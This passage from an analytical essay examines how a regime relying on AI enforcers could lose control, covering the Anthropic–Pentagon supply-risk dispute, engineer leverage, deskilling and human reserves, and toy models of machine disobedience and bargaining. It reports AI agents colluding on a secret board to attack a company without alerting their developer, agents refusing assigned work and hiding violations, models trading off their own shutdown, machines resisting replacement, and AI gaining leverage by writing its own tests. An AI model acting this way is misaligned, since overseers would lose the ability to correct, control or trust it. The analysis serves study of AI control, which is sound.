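On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law it applied is broader, and covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product in order to "deny" its use. Anthropic argued that these words referred to hostile acts. CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority gave both words neutral meanings, taking "manipulate" to mean control skilfully and "deny" to mean decline to allow.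 A supplier with good intentions could therefore still be a security risk.

The majority also thought that Anthropic's inability to reach deployed copies did not settle the matter. It reasoned that Anthropic influences Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department cannot keep using AI "trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deceptive, subversive acts, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

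The majority's technical point is sound. A customer can avoid a supplier's later changes by refusing all new versions, but its AI will soon be outdated. If it accepts them, it has to trust the supplier or rely on its own tests. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds that a vendor creates uncertainty for the military by reserving control over lawful uses of a critical system. But every AI supplier trains its own models, so a company that agreed to all lawful uses could still build a secret loyalty into its next version. The military can plan around an open restriction much more easily than a hidden one.

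Changing suppliers also would not remove the risk that a model has aims its developer never intended. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, made a related point at the hearing in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports him saying that, even setting aside the worry about an off switch, "The model is unpredictable."

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects it to grant the rehearing because it has reversed pro-executive rulings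 in three major cases since 2018. Until it acts, the ruling stands, and contractors may not use Claude on Pentagon contracts.

### What it took to replace Claude

Agencies that used Claude as an office tool dropped it almost at once. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The health department told its staff to find out what depended on Claude and look for alternatives.

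The military needed longer, so Trump allowed it six months. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by about the beginning of September. Anthropic had to keep supplying Claude in the meantime, and Trump threatened it with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company pointed out in court that the department was contradicting itself by forbidding its contractors to use a supposedly dangerous product while insisting on having it itself.

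The removal did not go as planned. After Lin's order in March, the administration allowed government employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. The second designation still restricted Pentagon contracts. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. It is unclear how much of Claude the military had removed by September.

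Finding another model was easy. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

Refitting everything built around Claude was harder. Trade associations told Lin's court that contractors had to re-engineer products for the military and that the order had thrown their work into disarray. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company in alarm. The appeals court accepted that Hegseth could ban Claude outright because examining every use by every major contractor would have been slow and expensive. This suggests the department had no ready list of where its contractors used Claude, and without such a list a customer cannot be sure it has removed a model completely.

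The cost to the government is hard to estimate. Anthropic told the court that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence-related customers, and several billion dollars in 2026. These forecasts don't include what the military or its contractors spent on switching. Contractors were still weighing that expense in the autumn, when lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised them to consider whether to give up Anthropic's products entirely.

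Six months is short compared with the years Iraq needed to rebuild an army, but the department was only replacing one AI model with another. The old supplier was cooperating, and people could do the work if a system was out of service. A faction without human staff would need the old machines to keep guarding its buildings while it installed the new ones. If the old machines had a reason to prevent their replacement, they would have six months to act.

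Trump could also threaten Anthropic because the police, prosecutors and courts who might carry out the threat did not need Claude to do so. A faction whose police were robots would have difficulty threatening the company that supplied them, because it would need another way to make an arrest if the robots refused.

### The June shut-off

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. Gunitsky recounts that the company responded by shutting both off for everyone, including Americans, until the department lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic presumably had no quick way to separate foreign users from the rest.

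The effect of such an order depends on where the model runs. Customers who use a model on the supplier's computers lose it as soon as the supplier closes access. A customer with a copy on its own computers, as the Pentagon has with Claude, can keep using it, at least until the copy becomes outdated or the hardware fails.

Gunitsky argues that most autocracies cannot build the most advanced AI and will have to rent it from abroad. The Emirates, for example, plan to have AI support half of their federal government's operations, but the American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate the giant data centre being built in Abu Dhabi. Washington could therefore interrupt services there by giving orders to the two companies, which are subject to American law.

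Rulers have long hired foreigners as guards. The Byzantine emperors had the Varangian Guard, and in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid American businessman Erik Prince's company half a billion dollars to raise a foreign battalion to defend against internal revolts. Such guards have no local following, like the Turks when they first arrived at Samarra. But a soldier far from home can ignore his own government's orders more easily than an American AI company can ignore the Commerce Department.

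The June order is evidence of what Washington can do rather than what it intends. A government that depended on those two models would have lost them, even though the order was not an attempt to extort anything from such a government.

### The digital praetorians

Besides any foreign suppliers, a ruler who replaced his enforcers with AI would depend on the engineers who run his systems. Gunitsky and Schneier, in their *Foreign Affairs* article on autocrats and AI, call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the guard that protected the Roman emperors and by the second century was auctioning off the empire.

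These engineers are dangerous because their work is too technical for the ruler to judge. He can tell whether a general has won a battle, but not whether an engineer has adjusted a surveillance system to overlook a particular conspirator. The ruler therefore exchanges many unreliable subordinates for a few whose disloyalty is harder to see. The Praetorian Guard brought down Nero by abandoning him for a rival, and engineers could likewise bring down a ruler without attacking him, by letting his warning systems fail at the right moment.

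If Gunitsky and Schneier are right, the faction's main danger still comes from people. If robots ignored the leader's orders, they might be obeying an engineer, and he couldn't tell whether the engineer or the AI itself was responsible. He could hire a second team of engineers to check the first, but he would have to trust them too.

The argument is convincing about sabotage, because an engineer who wants a system to fail or miss something has many ways to arrange it. The argument is less convincing about control, because engineers cannot fully judge their own systems either. Models like Claude can produce results that diverge from their trainers' goals, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in its ruling. An engineer who secretly trained a robot army to obey him could not be sure that it had learned only to obey, so he might take it from the ruler and then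 find that he could not command it either.

### If AI takes over engineering

The engineers might also lose their position to AI, if the researcher who told Gunitsky that the systems will soon run themselves is right. AI was already doing some of their work in 2026. Claude can carry out tasks with software tools without a person directing each step. In April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses Mythos to help defend computer systems and secure critical software, and both NASA and the National Security Agency reportedly began using the model. Human engineers would otherwise get some of their leverage from defending and securing systems.

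People still made the decisions that matter most for control. The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each version of Claude and chose whether to use it, and Anthropic's staff decided when to train a new one. An engineer who can reject a version for good reasons has real power over what the machines become. But if AI also writes the tests, runs them and summarises the results, and the engineer approves whatever passes because he can no longer follow the details, his control is only nominal and the AI has gained the leverage he lost.

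The change could be gradual, and a ruler might not notice it, because he could not judge the engineers' work before and would still receive the same reports from the same office. He might even welcome it, since the engineers would be easier to dismiss.

Gunitsky and Schneier are therefore right to worry about engineers as long as engineers understand the systems and can alter them. Engineers' loyalty matters less as AI does more of their work.

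### Who could hold the leverage

A faction that relied on AI enforcers could be dependent on any of four parties.

| Party | What it could do | What would counter it | Main weakness of the counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Restrict uses, withhold new versions or alter the next one | A tested copy on the faction's own computers, and a rival's model already in service | The copy becomes outdated, and running two systems costs more |
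| Foreign government | Order its companies to cut off models, chips or repairs | Domestic production, or suppliers in countries that are unlikely to act together | Few countries can build advanced AI |
| Engineers | Hide warnings, delay repairs or take command of the machines | Separate teams that check each other, and good pay | The teams could conspire, and the ruler cannot judge their work |
| The AI itself | Ignore orders, or resist retraining and replacement | People who can cut its power and a human force that can work without it | The faction may have dismissed them |

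Some of these remedies strengthen another party. A faction that built its own models would worry less about suppliers and foreign governments, but it would need many more engineers. If it then replaced those engineers with AI, it would lose the people most likely to notice the AI misbehaving. A second supplier is useful against the first, and might also help against a disobedient model if the two models did not share the same flaw. But the second model would have to be installed and working already. The Pentagon found a new supplier within hours and still allowed six months for the change.

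Suppliers, foreign governments and engineers may also be easier to bargain with than an AI. A supplier wants revenue, engineers want pay and safety, and a foreign government may want an alliance or a trade deal. It is much less clear what a faction could offer a misaligned AI, apart from a promise to leave it alone.

The faction would also have to work out who or what had caused a refusal. If its robots refused to clear a square, the supplier might have trained them to refuse such orders, a foreign government might have told the supplier to interfere, an engineer might have changed their instructions, or the AI might have aims of its own. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. This turned out to be because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version instead of the one made for government, and Anthropic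 worked with the agency and other companies to fix the problem.

That diagnosis was easy because the supplier was willing to help and nobody was hiding anything. A faction whose robots refused orders might get four different explanations, each from someone with a reason to lie. If it arrested the engineers for a refusal that came from the AI, it would lose the people most able to disconnect the AI.

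## Whether people kept in reserve can still do the work

A faction could keep its engineers and some of its soldiers on the payroll, then find years later that they no longer knew how to work without the machines. The best-known evidence that people lose skills this way comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark likely growths on the screen as the doctor works.

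### Colonoscopy with and without AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The centres were in a trial that switched the software on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The study compared unassisted examinations of 1,443 patients from about three months before and three months after the software's introduction. The 19 doctors, who had an average of 27.6 years' experience, found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4 per cent of patients before the introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards.

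The study was observational, and the software was not the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that doctors might have found fewer growths because they were busier or more tired. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits.

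Another reason for doubt is that doctors using the AI found growths in 25.3 per cent of patients, below the original 28.4 per cent. If they had simply come to depend on the AI, having it should probably have restored the old rate, whereas a heavier workload would have lowered the rate both with and without it. However, the shortfall with AI was small enough to be chance, and the unassisted rate still fell after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. In a reply to letters, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), three of the researchers described their work as generating a hypothesis rather than settling the question.

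*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) then reported a Norwegian trial of what happens when the software is taken away. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp, or growth, at least 5 millimetres across.

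| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the first and last phases. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish drop may have been temporary, since those doctors were still using AI on other days. But the Norwegian result does not rule out a modest loss, because its margin of error includes a fall of about five percentage points among the experienced doctors.

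A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unassisted detection, and the doctors who were already good at it improved. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring, but notes that the study covered one centre and that the software's developers were on the research team. A letter about the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without the software as with it. The letter suggests that the software may draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. If so, a doctor's total count could hold steady while their detection of dangerous growths got worse.

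*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a survey of American health workers in which 77 per cent of physicians were worried about losing skills. But the review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study, so the evidence that AI assistance causes lasting harm is still weak.

All these doctors continued to examine patients. People kept in reserve might do their work much less often. For example, an engineer whose job is to cut the power to a robot army could go ten years without doing it.

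### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the position of such an engineer in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The paper is mainly about chemical plants and similar facilities, where computers ran the process and a human operator stood by in case something went wrong. Designers automated whatever they could, often because they thought people unreliable, and left the operator with the tasks they had not managed to automate. The operator therefore had to handle the rarest and hardest situations with the least practice.

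Bainbridge starts with physical skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly, with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Because the skill fades without use, an expert who has spent years watching a computer run the process may perform like a novice when he takes over. He then can't easily tell whether the plant is behaving oddly or he has misjudged his last adjustment. Yet he usually takes over because something is wrong, so he needs more skill than usual.

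Knowledge fades too, since people recall most easily what they use often. Bainbridge thought people learned little about a process from classroom teaching unless they also practised. Operators also need to know the current state of the plant, which someone called in suddenly has had no time to learn. Those who ran a process by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing.

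Watching the machine does not keep a person ready either. Even highly motivated people lose focus after about half an hour of watching a display on which little happens. Making them write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they mean. If the computer decides faster and uses more information than a person can, the person cannot check each decision as it happens.

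Bainbridge proposed letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them simulators where that was impractical. She warned that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so training for extreme situations should teach operators general strategies rather than specific responses. Frequent breakdowns keep people in practice, so the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual.

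The paper is an argument supported by earlier studies and includes no new experiment. In a later assessment also titled *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch credits it with foreseeing problems that went on to cause accidents. The paper's reasoning also applies to a human reserve, but the reserve would be in a worse position because disobedient machines, unlike a broken valve, might try to stop people from intervening by locking the doors, cutting the radios or reporting false readings. The reserve would need to be better than people who handle ordinary breakdowns, yet it would have had less practice if the machines had worked well for years.

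### The US Navy's return to the sextant

The US Navy gave up a manual skill, celestial navigation, and then had to restore it. Navigators measure the angles of the sun and stars with a sextant to work out a ship's position. Satellite navigation made this seem unnecessary. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015) reports that the Navy's university training programme stopped teaching celestial navigation in 2000 and the Naval Academy stopped in 2006. The Navy brought the lessons back because an enemy could jam satellite signals or attack ships' computers. Lessons for ships' navigators resumed in 2011, according to KSL's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation*, and the academy's resumed in 2015.

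At first the academy taught only three hours of celestial navigation, within an existing course. The Navy's school for surface officers gave 26 hours of lessons and sextant practice, according to Ocean Navigator. From 2015 the Navy also required every ship to complete a day's work of celestial navigation daily. DVIDS's *Written in the Stars* describes an aircraft carrier whose crew did practise every day. But many navigators did not practise regularly despite the rule, according to an article in the naval magazine *Proceedings*, excerpted by the Libertarian Institute. Fewer than half of more than 1,000 students on the Navy's navigation courses had done the required work.

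The crew of the USS Essex, an amphibious assault ship, took celestial navigation more seriously. GeoGarage's *Ships must practice celestial navigation* (2025), a reprint of the same article, explains how the navigator, Lieutenant Commander Stanton, prepared them. She taught junior officers and quartermasters, the enlisted sailors who help navigate, first in theory and then with sextants on deck. During two ocean crossings, they plotted the ship's position by hand and compared their results with the satellite position to find their mistakes. They then sailed 1,800 nautical miles in five days without electronic navigation. The U.S. Navy's *Stars Guide Essex Home* adds that they did every calculation by hand and plotted the results on paper. The ship's true position was recorded but hidden from them.

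The voyage is good evidence that a well-prepared crew can do the job, but weaker evidence about the rest of the fleet, because the Essex had an enthusiastic navigator who proposed the test herself and had months to prepare.

In 2026, fifteen years after the first lessons in celestial navigation returned, the Navy was still expanding its training and working to make the skill routine. It had lengthened its course for ships' navigators from five weeks to seven, and its surface commander had ordered ships to practise celestial navigation whenever they crossed open ocean. An instructor quoted in the U.S. Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet* credits the longer course with a 17 per cent rise in enlisted students' pass rates. The rise is encouraging, but it does not show whether graduates can still find a position at sea a year later.

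### Noticing when the machine is wrong

People kept in reserve also have to realise when they are needed. In 2013 the minesweeper USS Guardian ran onto a reef in the Philippines because its digital chart put the reef in the wrong place. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Instill Fundamentals Seamanship and Navigation* explains that the crew trusted the electronic chart too much and did not check it. The sailors were on duty and had the authority to change course, but they saw no reason to do so while they trusted the chart.

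The chart was ordinary software. In the 2026 case of the Chinese ship, a chatbot wrongly reported nuclear parts on board, and an analyst caught the mistake, but only after aircraft had taken off. Both cases concern people whose job included checking, and neither shows how often soldiers or police reject a machine's advice in ordinary work.

A rejection rate would not be enough to judge people kept in reserve. Suppose a targeting system recommends 1,000 targets, 20 of them wrong. An officer who rejects exactly those 20 has a rejection rate of 2 per cent, but so does an officer who rejects 20 at random and, on average, catches fewer than one of the errors. To tell them apart, an examiner has to know which recommendations were wrong, which usually means planting some errors in an exercise. Bainbridge advised against making a working system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they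 would stop trusting it. Planting the errors in a separate exercise avoids that problem.

Manual training may help people notice errors as well as take over. The Navy's course starts with paper charts and sextants, then moves to electronic systems. Its supervisor, Walter O'Donnell, says students who learn in this order can look at the display and say, "that doesn't look right". This is a teacher's impression, but it fits Bainbridge's view that people understand a process by controlling it.

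### People who never learned

An experienced person who is out of practice can often recover with a refresher course. Iraq's rehired officers kept much of their skill for at least five years. Someone who has never done the work needs to learn it from someone who has.

Bainbridge warned in 1983 that the first automated plants relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators could not be expected to have the same skills. The colonoscopy trials provide little evidence about this danger because the Polish doctors had all trained long before the software arrived, and even the less experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial.

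A reserve corps can lose its skills while staying fully staffed. Suppose a faction keeps 2,000 engineers and guards whose careers last 25 years, so that about 80 retire each year. If the faction replaced them with recruits who had only ever supervised the machines, the corps would still number 2,000 after 12 years, but almost half its members would never have done the work by hand. The remaining veterans would be the oldest members and the next to retire.

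The Navy could restore celestial navigation partly because other people had kept it up, including cadets at the US Merchant Marine Academy, who never stopped learning to use a sextant. gCaptain's *CELNAV US Merchant Marine Cadets Help Navy Knock Rust Off Sextants* describes what happened when four of them joined the destroyer USS Benfold. An officer who admitted to being rusty challenged them to work with the ship's quartermasters and navigate from Japan to Guam without satellites. The skill is also easy to preserve, because the stars look much the same as they did in 2000 and old textbooks still apply. But a faction's power grid and robots would change every few years, so instructions for disconnecting them would go out of date.

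Better tools can make some skills not worth preserving. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade says he once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, better technology lets them deal with many of those complications without opening it. In a hospital, new tools can solve problems that arise with the old ones. But a faction keeps people in reserve in case the new tools are themselves the problem, so it cannot rely on better tools to make the reserve's skills unnecessary.

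### What a reserve would have to practise

The reserve would need to do the job regularly with the machines off. In their letter about the Polish study, van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling periods of work without AI and keeping separate records of how well people perform with and without it. A reserve could do the same, so that good results from engineers using AI tools would not count as evidence that they could do the job without them.

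If the president's 20,000 police robots recharge at 40 depots around the capital, her engineers could shut down one depot by hand each week. Each shutdown would put about 500 robots out of service for a day, and the engineers would cover every depot in 40 weeks. During a shutdown, they would have to keep the electricity on in nearby hospitals and talk to one another without the usual network. Soldiers would practise getting the engineers to the depots and protecting them. The real machines would presumably cooperate with an exercise, so a second team of people could play disobedient ones by blocking roads or sending false readings.

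How often each person should take part is uncertain. The colonoscopy trials did not compare different amounts of practice, and Bainbridge's short spell in each shift was only a suggestion. Throwing a switch probably needs less repetition than diagnosing an unfamiliar fault, and people can practise fighting as a unit only when the whole unit is present. If the 40 shutdowns each involved 50 of the 2,000 people in the corps, everyone would take part about once every nine months, which seems too seldom for the harder tasks. Simulators and smaller exercises could provide practice in between.

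Recruits should do the work themselves in these exercises while veterans watch and correct them. Otherwise the most skilled people would take the difficult jobs, because that is the quickest way to finish, and the faction would not learn who could replace them.

Practice against real machines also carries a risk that the Essex crew did not face. An AI system could record the shutdowns and identify the roads, switches and radio channels the reserve relied on. The faction could vary the methods and rehearse some of them at sites without networked cameras, but a reserve that kept everything secret would get too little practice.

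The tests would need to be hard enough that people could fail. The Essex's navigators could not see their true position, and reserve engineers likewise should not know in advance which depot they must shut down or what will go wrong. Commanders who wanted good results would have reason to choose an easy depot and send their best team, so someone outside the reserve should pick the depot, the day and the people.

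## When orders become unenforceable, and what the enforcer can then demand

Even a well-trained reserve may be too small to stop the machines. The first model below shows how the number of people needed depends largely on how many machines disobey at once. The second, a bargaining model, shows what machines could demand from a ruler who cannot stop them. Both are illustrations with invented numbers.

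### How much disobedience a ruler could defeat

Let *M* be the strength of the machine force and *H* the strength of the human force. Each unit of human force is worth *k* units of machine force in a fight. A share *s* of the machines disobeys, and the rest fight for the ruler. She can override the disobedient machines if

*kH* + (1 − *s*)*M* > *sM*.

Everything on her side is on the left, and everything against her is on the right. Solving for *s* gives the largest share she can tolerate, which cannot exceed 1:

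*s*∗ = (*kH* + *M*)/(2*M*).

With *M* = 100 and *k* = 1, it rises with the size of the human force:

| Human force *H* | Tolerable share *s*∗ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 1 |

At exactly *s*∗ the two sides are equal, so in practice she needs a small margin.

If the president has 20,000 police robots and a brigade of 4,000 soldiers, each worth one robot, she can tolerate disobedience by 60 per cent of the robots. Without the brigade she can still tolerate 50 per cent. The brigade makes little difference as long as only some robots disobey, so a faction could reasonably conclude that it does not need one.

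A faction needs human soldiers much more if its robots are likely to fail together. Suppose each of the president's 20,000 robots has a 5 per cent chance of disobeying. If the chances are independent, about 1,000 will disobey and the other 19,000 can stop them. If all the robots share a single flaw, there is a 5 per cent chance that all of them will disobey. The president then wins only if *kH* is greater than *M*, which means each of her 4,000 soldiers would have to be worth more than five robots.

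Soldiers could be worth that much if they attacked the robots' supplies. If closing the charging depots left only one robot in ten working, the brigade would face 2,000 robots instead of 20,000. In the formula, this has the same effect as raising *k* from 1 to 10. Seizing fuel or ammunition could have a similar effect. So could cutting communications, though that does little against robots that can operate without a signal. Closing the depots would also stop any robots that still obeyed, so the city would have few police until the depots reopened.

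Some machines might neither obey nor resist. Davidson suggests that a coup plotter needs only a tenth of the machines if the rest do nothing, which follows from the same arithmetic. If 80 machines out of 100 do nothing and the ruler has no human force, she loses if 11 of the other 20 disobey. With a human force of 40, she would win even if all 20 disobeyed.

The model leaves out several things that would hurt her. It adds up strengths as if everyone fought at once on open ground, but the robots may already hold the parliament building and the depots. *H* should count only soldiers who would fight, and in 2023 most of the Russian troops on Wagner's route stood aside. She also cannot observe *s* in advance.

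### Do copies act together?

Experiments with AI agents suggest that copies of one model often behave alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same moment, 18 gave their part of the project the same name. In a pricing game, agents told to maximise their own profits matched one another's prices to the penny, even without a private channel for making a deal.

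But copies can also fight. In another of these experiments, Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The copies sabotaged one another's work and locked one another out. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the runs ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. A ruler might therefore be able to divide identical machines by giving them conflicting orders, but this may work less well as models improve.

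Agents have also organised themselves when their developer meant them to work alone. OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents a very hard cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 of them found one another on a secret message board and formed a hierarchy, and roughly 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Some gave up their own chance of success to help the group, and none alerted OpenAI. The 1,200 were at most 6 per cent of the total, few enough that the ruler in the model could easily defeat them if the rest fought for her. The investigators examined only part of the episode and relied on AI to read the records, so they may have missed something.

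Refusal can also spread from one machine to others. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), in *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), reports that Anthropic asked a group of agents to find training data that might cause misalignment and that human reviewers would probably miss. One agent wrote in their shared notepad that it was uncomfortable evading safety monitoring. The others followed its example, and together they refused the task. Slow progress alerted a human supervisor only after three days. The agents' objection was arguably a good one, but a ruler would have the same difficulty if robots began copying an objection that was unjustified.

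Why AI agents cooperate affects what would make them stop. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) point out that agents that cooperate only because they share goals should stop when their goals diverge, whereas agents that care about the group may continue. They put three models in a simulation where each agent earned credits to pay for its own upkeep. OpenAI's GPT Sol 5.6 often accepted its own shutdown in exchange for many credits for a copy described as its "continuation", but almost never did so for an otherwise identical copy described as a "fork". Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cooperated with nearly every other model, whether or not it was a copy of itself. Perrault and Wilder doubt that such results predict behaviour in new settings, because small changes in wording altered the models' choices so much.

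Two theoretical arguments give further reason for caution. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers whether AI systems with different goals might help one another gain power and share the results. If they would, a ruler who bought robots from two suppliers could still face both sets at once. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models mathematically how lineages of AI systems grow or shrink over successive generations. When the members of a lineage choose independently, some can be aligned while others pursue their own ends, which hedges the lineage against shocks. Full alignment is the best strategy for growth under a narrower range of conditions if all members must act alike.

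This evidence doesn't show how likely a whole robot army would be to disobey together. It comes from tests of software agents, and robots in different places would at least face different situations, which might make them less likely to act alike. But a ruler could not safely assume that half her machines would stay loyal, so she should size her human force for the case in which none do.

### Losing control before the last dismissal

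A ruler whose human force is too small can still regain control if she recruits enough people before the machines secure themselves. The machines are secure once they hold enough depots, spare parts and power stations to beat any force she could raise.

Suppose it would take at least 10,000 soldiers, able to close the depots, to defeat all 20,000 robots. The president has 10,000 and dismisses 1,000 a year for ten years. Each year of dismissals adds four months to the time she would need to rebuild the force, because she would have more places to fill and fewer veterans to train recruits. Meanwhile the robots take over more guard posts and warehouses, so the time they need to secure themselves falls by three months a year.

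| Years since dismissals began | Soldiers left | Rebuild time (months) | Time the robots need (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 8,000 | 8 | 34 |
| 4 | 6,000 | 16 | 28 |
| 6 | 4,000 | 24 | 22 |
| 8 | 2,000 | 32 | 16 |
| 10 | 0 | 40 | 10 |

She loses enforceable control late in the sixth year, while more than 4,000 soldiers are still on the payroll. People may not notice, because the robots still obey. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar situation, in which an organisation keeps its legal authority and physical access to an AI system but struggles to intervene because it has no workable alternative.

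The figures in the table apply only if she starts recruiting as soon as the robots start securing themselves. If she takes six months to notice, she loses control about ten months earlier. If the robots react to the recruitment itself, as the Janissaries reportedly reacted to Osman II's plan, she has even less time.

In practice, rebuild times would rise unevenly. Iraq trained its first new battalion within months, but its new army still depended on foreign supply five years later. A ruler who needed only riflemen to surround the depots might still be able to regain control long after the point the table suggests, while one who needed experienced commanders or specialist engineers might lose that ability much sooner.

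Once a leader would need longer to recruit human enforcers than her robots would need to secure themselves, she can no longer count on regaining control by recruitment alone. She might still recover if an ally lent her an army, or if the robots wore out faster than the factories replaced them. She could also take her time recruiting if the robots never tried to secure themselves, but her recovery would then depend on their behaviour, since she could not have forced them to allow it.

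### How economists explain hold-up

A ruler who cannot override her machines may still be able to reach an agreement with them. The economics of hold-up, first developed to study firms, explains why the terms get worse for one side as it depends more on the other.

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, imagine a printer who installs a press for a publisher. The publisher agrees to pay $5,500 a day, which just covers the printer's $1,500 in running costs and the $4,000 daily cost of the press. A second publisher would pay only $3,500 to use the press where it stands. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can break his promise and cut his payment almost to $3,500, gaining nearly $2,000 a day, because the printer will still do better to accept than to switch. Without a second publisher, he could gain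 up to $3,000 a day, since moving the press elsewhere would earn the printer only $1,000 a day beyond its running costs.

The printer can also exploit the publisher. A newspaper that misses a day's edition loses that day's sales, so the printer can demand more money by threatening to stop the press, perhaps with an invented breakdown. Klein and his co-authors note that such a threat can work even if it is illegal, because the newspaper would suffer before a court could act. They suggest this may be why newspapers usually own their presses while book publishers, who are less rushed, usually do not. The printer's threat is the closer parallel to an army of robots, because a ruler facing a riot has even less time than a newspaper.

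Oliver Williamson pointed out that a buyer may have many possible suppliers before a deal begins and very few afterwards. A government could likewise choose freely among robot makers before it bought an army, then find that no other force could replace the one it had.

Firms can protect themselves by signing long-term contracts or owning the equipment they depend on. Courts enforce some contracts, and the threat of losing future business enforces others. The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart explained in 1986 that ownership matters because no contract can list every possible use of an asset. The owner holds the residual rights, which are the rights to decide whatever the contract leaves open.

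Owning its robots would not protect a faction if they disobeyed. A publisher who owns a press can call the police if someone refuses to hand it over, but a faction whose police are robots has residual rights and nobody to enforce them. Klein and colleagues recognised a milder form of this problem in firms, where an employee with special knowledge of a machine can still cheat its owner. Another defence they mention is keeping standby facilities that would otherwise not be worth the money. A reserve of human enforcers would be one such facility.

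The theory's standard example is General Motors (GM) and Fisher Body, which made GM's car bodies. Klein (1988), in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*, revisited the case and traced the potential for hold-up to investments useful mainly to one partner. Later research in primary records found the usual account grossly inaccurate, so the case is poor evidence for the theory, but the reasoning about fallbacks does not depend on it.

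### What a weaker fallback costs the ruler

In a simple bargain, cooperation between the ruler and the machine force produces a total value of *V*. If it breaks down, the ruler can secure *r* without the machines, and the machine force can secure *e* without her. Each side must get at least its fallback, and they split the rest equally. The ruler therefore receives

*r* + (*V* − *r* − *e*)/2.

Every point she loses from her own fallback costs her half a point, as does every point the machines add to theirs. With *V* = 100, the results are:

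| Situation | *r* | *e* | Ruler receives | Machine force receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She keeps a strong human force | 60 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| She has dismissed most of it | 10 | 0 | 55 | 45 |
| The machines can partly supply themselves | 10 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| The machines can almost do without her | 10 | 90 | 10 | 90 |

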